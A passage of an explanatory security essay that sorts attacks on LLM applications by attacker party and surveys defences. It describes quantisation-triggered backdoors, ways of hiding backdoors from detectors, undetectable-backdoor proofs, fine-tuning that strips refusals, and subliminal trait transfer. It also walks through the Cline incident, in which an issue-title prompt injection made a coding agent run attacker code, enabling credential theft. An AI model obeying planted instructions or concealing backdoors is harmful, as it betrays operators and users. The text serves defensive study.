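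Some suppliers distribute an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that adjusts a base model for a particular task. The result is

θ = θ₀ + Δ

where θ₀ is the base model and Δ is the adapter's contribution. If the company receives the adapter separately, it can remove it and return to θ₀. If the supplier has already merged the two, the company receives only the sum. It can still calculate Δ if it has a trusted copy of the base model, but honest fine-tuning changes parameters too, so a difference isn't proof of an attack.

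A model can also pass its tests and become harmful when a customer compresses it. Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values so that the model needs less memory. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* how a supplier can take advantage of the rounding:

1. The attacker trains a harmful model, with parameters θ_h.
2. For each parameter, the attacker calculates the range of values that would round to the same number.
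3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps each parameter within its range. This produces the model to publish, θ_p.

If Q stands for the rounding, then

Q(θ_p) = Q(θ_h)

The published model behaves well at full precision, but quantising it restores the harmful behaviour. The attacker has to predict which quantisation method customers will use, but a few methods are very common. The mail company should therefore test the quantised version it will run.

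### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

To find a backdoor, a customer usually has to discover a trigger that nobody has described. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) published research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for possible triggers. It also looks for unusual activity inside the model. Microsoft claims a low rate of false alarms, according to The Hacker News (2026).

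That approach depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used only part of Microsoft's method, but it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning or tone is harder to recover than a fixed phrase. *BackFlush* (2026) similarly criticizes several other detectors for largely assuming a narrow and explicit trigger.

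Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models, each with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, to test detection more systematically. They assumed that the customer has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

In their most successful method, the researchers inserted each of about 24,000 candidate words or fragments into around 150 prompts and measured how often each candidate produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's parameters to search for a trigger directly never found it, and found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

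Those results make the simple method look better than it is, because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates and knew where in the prompt to insert it. Even with this help, testing one model took about 3.6 million prompts. If the trigger consisted of two fragments from the same list, a tester would have to try 576 million ordered pairs. A trigger that depends on the subject of a conversation may not appear on any such list.

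Jailbreaks also make it harder to identify the real trigger. In one of the models, 97 percent of the random candidates also produced the unwanted behaviour, so ranking first did not distinguish the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues could filter out many false candidates by measuring how an input changed the link between the behaviour and the model's parameters. They also suggest that customers should be suspicious of any model that is unusually easy to jailbreak, even if the cause is unclear.

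An attacker can try to hide from such methods. In another experiment, the researchers trained backdoored models to match a clean model's internal activity whenever the trigger was absent. This worked in several small and medium-sized models when the backdoor made replies negative. When the backdoor was meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests, the concealment training reduced its average success rate with the trigger from about 39 to 9 percent. The training also ruined the general abilities of one 8-billion-parameter model.

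Some triggers may be detectable without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculated a statistic from the parameters that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the tests used two small models, and the overall ranking failed on some models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual location in the parameters, so a better way of combining the locations might recover it.

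Researchers also hope to recognise backdoors by studying the internal features a model uses to represent its input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in two models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Switching off some features disabled the backdoor. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the trigger themselves, and an ordinary customer would not know this.

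A detector that finds some backdoors may still be unable to show that a model is safe. Tanveer tested a scanner that labelled each of 22 models either backdoored or suspicious. It labelled four of the five backdoored models correctly, but it labelled the fifth suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. It labelled no clean model backdoored, but 17 models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 16 percent.

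Even a low false-alarm rate would matter on a large registry. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean models would raise about 12 false alarms for every backdoor it found. A company could reasonably use such a scanner to decide which models need a closer look, but a clean result would be weak evidence of safety.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

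Better detectors might solve some of these problems, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test can detect. It gives separate proofs for a tester who can only submit inputs and one who can inspect the whole model.

The proof for the first kind of tester applies to any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures. In simplified form, the backdoored classifier f′ is

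f′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer if x contains a valid signature; otherwise f(x)

where f is the honest classifier. The attacker can hide a signature in an input by changing it slightly. To find an input on which f′ and f differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. If the scheme is secure, that would take an infeasible amount of computation. Someone who can read the parameters might, however, notice the part that checks signatures.

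The other proof covers testers who have the parameters and even the training data, but it applies only to much simpler models. In one, the trainer picks features at random and then learns how to combine them. A malicious trainer picks the features from a slightly different distribution, which creates the backdoor. Distinguishing the two distributions would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The researchers gave a similar proof, under another assumption, for a simple neural network with random features.

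Both results assume that the attacker controls the training, that the tester has limited computing power, and that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. Neither proves that someone can hide a backdoor from a tester who has the parameters of a modern language model. The failures in *ToxScreen* may therefore reflect weak methods rather than an unavoidable limit. The proof about testers who can only submit inputs is more relevant to a hosted model, where the supplier keeps the parameters. Such a supplier could also put the secret check in ordinary code around the model, which customers can't see either.

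### Acceptance tests and containment

An acceptance test checks how a component behaves before the company starts using it. For an email connector, the company could send a message from a test account and compare the recipients on the mail server with those in the model's request. This test would have exposed postmark-mcp only if the company had repeated it at version 1.0.16. For a model, the company can use examples from its own work, including questions about payments and confidential documents. It should run the same examples after every update and compare the answers with the previous version's. A hosted model also needs regular tests, because its supplier can replace it without the company installing anything.

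No set of examples can include every possible trigger, so Vassilev and colleagues' advice to assume that the model will misbehave applies here too. If the mail server checks the employee's rights and a policy checks each recipient, a backdoored model can't send a client's contract to a stranger just by requesting it.

Those limits depend on the software that enforces them. A hostile package running in the same program as the policy checks could change their results or skip them. The company should run connectors and less trusted packages separately from that program, give each only the credentials it needs, and keep the code around the policy checks small enough to review.

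## Does knowing the party tell you the defence?

A company can usually find out who is able to write to an input, and it has to decide which defences to pay for. Classifying attacks by party helps if knowing the party leads to the right defence. That depends on three claims:

1. Every malicious input has an identifiable party behind it.
2. The party's position determines what the attack can reach, when it acts and how long it lasts.
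3. Those facts determine which defences can work.

If all three are true, the mail company can work out its defences from its list of inputs without studying individual attacks. This would save a lot of work, because attackers keep inventing new wordings, while the set of people who can email the company or edit its documents changes slowly.

### Who is behind an input

A simple way to find the party is to check who had write access where the hostile material entered the system. Permissions and sign-in records show who had access, but not what they intended. This rule works well for a stranger's email, but less well when one person brings another's text into the system or when nobody seems to have written anything hostile.

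If an employee unknowingly pastes a web page's hidden instruction into the chat, the rule classes her as the attacker, because only she can type there. Vassilev and colleagues would class the page's author as the attacker. The security company NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) describes other ways to get someone to submit a hostile prompt. An attacker can persuade a user to enter it, or build a web page that makes the user's browser send it to a site where she is signed in. The rule still identifies the chat box as needing a control, but a company that relied on it to find the attacker would investigate the wrong person.

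The rule works better for a colleague who edits a shared document. The colleague has write access, so they count as a content planter, and the defences against planted content apply. The company can also look up who made the edit and discipline them, which it can't do with a stranger.

However, OWASP points out that the search index is a separate target from the documents. Someone who can write to the index can change what a search returns, or give a passage a false source or date, without touching any document. Deleting the colleague's text may also leave copies in the index or among saved replies. And the colleague may have innocently copied the text from a client's email, in which case applying the rule would identify the colleague but not the author.

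A single web page can enter a system at two points. Suppose a page gives a false account number for one of the company's suppliers. Its author is a training-data writer if a model developer's crawler copied the page last year, and a content planter if the assistant's web search returns it today. Under the rule, the author can belong to both classes, and both are useful to know because blocking the page stops the assistant from retrieving it, but a model that learned the number during training may go on repeating it.

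### Customers who remove refusals

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model to remove its refusals can write to the training file, so under the rule they are a training-data writer. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a provider usually doesn't repeat its expensive preference training after a customer's fine-tuning, so it implicitly assumes that the model's refusals will survive.

*SafeTuneBed* likens this attack to data poisoning, because the bad examples are hard to spot and they overwrite what the model learned earlier. The classification correctly points the provider to the file and the training process. *Antibody* (2026) assumes that the provider fully controls that process, even though the customer chooses the data.

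Other defences against training-data writers don't fit this case. Provenance records add little, because the provider already knows whose file it is. In ordinary poisoning, the owner of the resulting model is a victim, but here the customer may have wanted a model that no longer refuses. The customer may also have done nothing wrong. *Antibody* allows for customers who include harmful examples by accident, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that even data with no overtly harmful content can weaken refusals. A filter for harmful text would miss such data, and testing the model on the customer's task may not reveal the damage.

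The provider therefore needs to test refusals after each fine-tuning job. It can also change its own safety training in advance. One method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal representations during that training so that later fine-tuning changes them less. According to *SafeTuneBed*, a model fine-tuned under such defences should still refuse harmful requests and do the customer's legitimate task well. Against customers who remove refusals deliberately, the provider can use the same account limits and bans that it uses against jailbreakers. The provider should therefore combine the defences for two parties, even though only one person is involved.

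### When one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from text that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

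1. They told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. In many cases it named the teacher's animal more often than before.

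This happens partly because the teacher and student started with the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves such a student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect didn't appear when they started from different models.

The rule classifies whoever ran the teacher as a training-data writer. That is the right party, but it suggests the wrong defence, since reading and filtering the data can't remove a trait that the text doesn't mention. Recording which model generated each example is more useful, as is being careful with output from a model that shares the student's starting parameters. There may be no attacker, because the person running the teacher might not know about the trait.

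The danger may be modest. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the student. They used LoRA, a common kind of adapter, which leaves each original table of parameters W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two much smaller tables that the training adjusts, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complex it can be. In one model, 8.9 percent of replies mentioned wolves before training. After training, the share was 1 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. At rank 32, it fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers left out the default system prompt that the student had seen during training. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using an adapter.

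Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable method of attack, but it is still relevant because fine-tuning services typically use LoRA or something similar, and companies often keep the same system prompt in training and use. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish.

Earlier defences required the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose one that doesn't. The developer has the teacher generate datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. The changes to the parameters should differ from task to task, except for the part that carries the trait. The method estimates the direction of that part as

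û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the changes disagree. The developer can then exaggerate û in the model to see what it does. In tests with animal preferences, the model began mentioning the animal in replies to unrelated questions, and removing û suppressed the preference with little effect on the tasks.

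The calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a way of screening for traits that people then have to interpret. The calculation also needs several datasets from the same teacher, so a company that buys one finished dataset couldn't use it without access to the teacher.

### When an agent writes the input

An agent can also write material that another agent reads. The mail assistant might save a summary of a client's complaint, and an agent in the accounts department might later use that summary to decide on a refund. The mail assistant had write access to the summary, so it counts as a content planter under the rule.

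This is correct but incomplete. The accounts agent should treat the summary as untrusted content, but the company can't discipline the mail assistant, and an instruction in the summary may have come from the client's email. To find the person responsible, the company has to know what the assistant read before it wrote the summary. Labels like those in CaMeL could carry that information from one agent to the next.

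For systems with several agents, OWASP similarly advises that an agent shouldn't trust a message just because it trusts the sender, since an outsider may have influenced the sender. OWASP also recommends putting the checks in the software that carries messages between agents instead of in the agents' prompts, which planted text might override.

In these cases, the rule reliably identifies a point of entry, which is enough to decide where to put a filter or permission check. It identifies the attacker only if the person who put the text there also wrote it. A company that wants to ban, discipline or sue someone must therefore also find out who wrote the text and whether they meant harm.

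### From an issue title to a software release

An attacker can also change position partway through an attack. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about 5 million installations. The attacker seems to have started with only an account on GitHub, where Cline's developers keep its code.

Anyone with an account can open an issue there to report a bug or suggest a feature. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent based on Claude to assess and answer new issues. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands on the machine it used. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw later that month. Writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, he describes how an attacker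 could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title. The application copies the title directly into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows the instructions and installs a package that the attacker has prepared. The installer runs the attacker's code.
3. The agent's job had no access to the publishing credentials and couldn't change Cline's source code. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The attacker's code fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes older entries, and the attacker's code replaces them with hostile files under the same names.
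4. The nightly job loads the hostile files, which copy its publishing credentials.
5. The attacker uses those credentials to publish an ordinary release, because they work for both the nightly and the regular versions.

GitHub had made the cache easier to attack a month earlier. Until November 2025, it removed excess entries once a day. It then began removing them as soon as a cache passed the limit, so one run of the agent could empty the cache and refill it.

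Khan tested the opening steps on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time. In Gray Swan's competition, only 0.5 percent of attacks on the same model had succeeded. The two results are compatible because the competition averaged over many attackers and scenarios, while Khan wrote his instruction for one job, so a company that lets an agent run commands can't rely on the competition's average.

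Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and got no response to it or to several later messages. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also tried to cancel its credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm. It checked a management page that showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked. Eight days later, someone used it to publish Cline 2.3.0, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

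The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was unchanged. That is true of what the attacker chose to install, but the attacker could have used the same credential to deliver malware. OpenClaw itself had full access to the machines, whose owners hadn't agreed to install it.

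It isn't certain that the attacker began with an issue title. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3, but he could say only that the agent was the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more confidently that the attacker found Khan's demonstration before he published his findings and used it against the agent. Willison (2026) also treats the shared cache as the link between the agent and the stolen credentials. The unauthorised release did happen, and the route Khan described is the most likely explanation for it.

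If that explanation is right, the attacker held at least two positions. They resembled a user because they could start the agent at any time by opening an issue, and a content planter because the agent worked for Cline's maintainers and was supposed to process the issue as data. Once they had the npm credential, they could also act as a supplier to everyone who installed Cline.

The attack's timing and persistence changed with the attacker's position. The issue title could take effect within minutes, while the hostile cache had to wait for the nightly job. Cline thought it had deleted the stolen credential, but the credential still worked eight days later, and OpenClaw stayed on each machine until someone removed it. Because the agent's job had limited permissions, someone who assessed only the issue title could easily have concluded that the worst outcome was a silly comment. A party's position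 describes one step of an attack well, but an attacker can use that step to gain another party's access.

Defences from three of the four classes could have broken the chain:

- Against users, Cline could have let only trusted contributors start the agent.
- Against content planters, it could have removed the agent's ability to run commands and write files, as Khan recommends. A fooled model could then have done little except give a bad answer.
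- Against suppliers, Cline's customers could have pinned an earlier version or waited three days before installing a new one. Cline itself could have used separate credentials for its nightly versions and required proof of which build produced each release.

Defences for training data would not have helped, because nobody changed that data. The shared cache doesn't belong to any of the four classes. It was an ordinary weakness in how the project built its software, and Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of real vulnerabilities suggesting that companies should secure the whole system, including its software, networks and storage.

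### Defences that work against every party

All four parties can cause the same harmful action. Suppose the mail assistant sends a client's contract to a stranger:

- A dishonest employee may have asked it to.
- The stranger may have planted an instruction in an email.
- Someone may have poisoned the training data so that a certain phrase triggers the request.
- The model's supplier may have put the same behaviour directly into its parameters.

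In each case, the mail server receives a request to send the same file to the same address. In the notation y = M_θ(s, u, r), hostile text in u or r and hostile changes to θ can cause an action only through the model's output y. A check on y by the surrounding code c therefore applies to all these attacks and doesn't need to identify the attacker.

nccdavid takes this idea further by treating the model itself as a potential attacker, whatever the source of its input. Designers should then deny the model access to anything that they would not give an attacker, especially if it reads untrusted data. Taken literally, this would leave the mail assistant without a mailbox. But it is a good test of whether a design depends on the model behaving well.

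The most important common defence is to enforce limits on the application's actions with ordinary software, not just with the prompt. OWASP recommends that a system refuse every action nobody has explicitly allowed, and that an agent's credentials work only for its current task.

Safe output handling protects other programs from what the model writes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an application may put the model's text on a web page or use it to build a command. If text on a web page contains a script, the browser could run it. The application can prevent this by encoding the output so that the browser displays the script as text. Punctuation can also cause errors, as in nccdavid's example of a file in which commas separate the columns. If the mail assistant produced a list of payments in this format, an extra comma in a client's name could move every later value in that row into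 the wrong column.

Logs help the company find out what happened, including when the apparent attacker only passed on someone else's text. OWASP recommends recording which passages the model received, which documents they came from, and a hash of each. Without these records, the company may be unable to tell whether a poisoned document influenced an answer. The logs also need protection because they can contain copies of the same confidential material.

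A company also has to decide what happens when a check breaks. OWASP warns that an application may skip its permission check, or return an old saved answer, if part of the system stops responding. An attacker could cause that failure on purpose. Refusing the request is safer, even though employees will sometimes have to wait.

The limits of these defences depend on the party. They can stop a poisoned model from sending a contract, but the model can still give an employee a false answer that no policy forbids. They also don't control hostile code that runs outside the model, as in the postmark-mcp and LiteLLM attacks, or prevent a jailbreak that produces only text.

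A company therefore can't choose all its defences just by knowing which party controls the input. The choice also depends on what the application can do and what its owner is worried about. OWASP gives the example of a system whose owner fears only data leaks. If the system has no way to send data to an attacker, the owner doesn't need to treat planted instructions as a risk.

Knowing the party is most useful for deciding how to keep hostile material out and what to clean up afterwards:

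| | User | Content planter | Training-data writer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account, or another way to submit prompts | The ability to write something the application reads | The ability to add or change training examples | A component that the company installs or connects to |
| Timing | During use, with immediate retries | Before the application reads the text | Before training, perhaps months before use | At installation, or with any update |
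| Persistence | Usually one conversation, unless the application saves something | Until someone removes the text and every copy or note based on it | Until the company retrains or replaces the model | Until someone removes the component; stolen credentials can last longer |
| Usual victims | The company, other users, or outsiders harmed by what the model writes | The user whose request brings in the text, and the company | Anyone who uses the model, or those who use the trigger | Every customer who installs the component |
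| Recovery | Restrict the account and reverse any actions | Delete the text, indexed copies and saved notes | Return to a clean model or retrain without the poisoned data | Replace the component and change every credential it could reach |
| Best-fitting defences | Refusal training, classifiers, account limits, and checks on the user's own rights | Fewer privileges after reading outside text, separate planning, and labels on data | Provenance records, limits per source, delays before training, and tests on likely targets | Pinned versions, signatures, delayed updates, isolation, and acceptance tests |

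### Who can apply each defence

Even when a company knows which defence it needs, another organisation may control the part of the system where it belongs. OWASP separates hosted models, models that a company runs itself, and models that it trains or adapts. Applied to the main defences, its division of responsibilities looks roughly like this:

| Defence | Hosted model | Model obtained elsewhere and run by the company | Model trained or adapted by the company |
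|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and resistance to planted instructions | Supplier | Model's developer | Company, which may inherit some from a base model |
| Classifiers and detectors | Supplier; the company can add its own | Company | Company |
| Account limits | Supplier for its customers; company for its own users | Company | Company |
| Checks on training data | Supplier | Model's developer | Company for its own data; original developer for the rest |
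| Checks on model files | Supplier | Company | Company |
| Limits on actions, output handling and application logs | Company | Company | Company |

The last row is the same in every arrangement. A company that rents a model can't inspect its parameters or clean its training data, but it can still decide which tools the model may use and what happens to its output. So the company has the most control over the defences that work against several parties. Control is split when the company fine-tunes a hosted model, because the company chooses the examples and the supplier runs the training.

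If a company can't apply a defence itself, OWASP advises it to require the defence from its supplier and ask for evidence. Suppliers often say little about their security, so the company may have to accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier. The company also needs to check the details of the service. For example, a "private instance" may be only a private connection to a model that runs on shared machines. Other useful questions are how long the supplier keeps prompts, who can read them, and whether the supplier trains on them.

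Running a model in-house keeps prompts and documents on the company's own machines, but it makes the company, rather than a hosting supplier, responsible for stopping attackers from changing the installed model. OWASP adds that the company should compare the two options fairly, since a supplier may protect its servers better than the company can protect its own.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, divides duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy and maintain it. Data Custodians control access to the data the model or system needs and protect its integrity. End-users use the system. One organisation can have several roles. The mail company is a Developer because it fine-tuned the model, a System Operator because it runs the assistant, and a Data Custodian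 because it controls the mailbox and shared documents.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of its provisions cover defences discussed above:

- Permissions: Developers and System Operators shall give the system only the access to other systems that it needs.
- Training data: Developers shall document where they got public training data. They should record at least each page's address and the time they collected it, which lets them check later whether a reported poisoning attack reached their data.
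- Model files: Developers shall publish hashes for the components they provide to others.
- Testing: Developers and System Operators shall repeat evaluations on any released model that they intend to use.
- Logs: System Operators shall log system and user actions. They should also analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour.
- Recovery: Developers and System Operators shall create and test a recovery plan. System Operators should be able to restore a version known to be good.

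These provisions fit some attacks better than others. Restoring an old version doesn't help if the base model was already poisoned. ETSI acknowledges that some of Developers' duties apply less well to open-source models. The mail company downloaded its base model and may have no contract that obliges the original developer to help. If the company uses a poorly documented model, ETSI requires it to record why, assess the risk and add other controls.

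When Developers can't resolve a threat, ETSI requires them to inform System Operators, who must then inform End-users. Planted instructions are currently one such threat. An employee would learn that the mail assistant might follow instructions in a stranger's email, and what to watch for when it does. The stranger has no duties under the standard, so the company is responsible for the text in that email because it controls the mailbox and operates the assistant that reads it.
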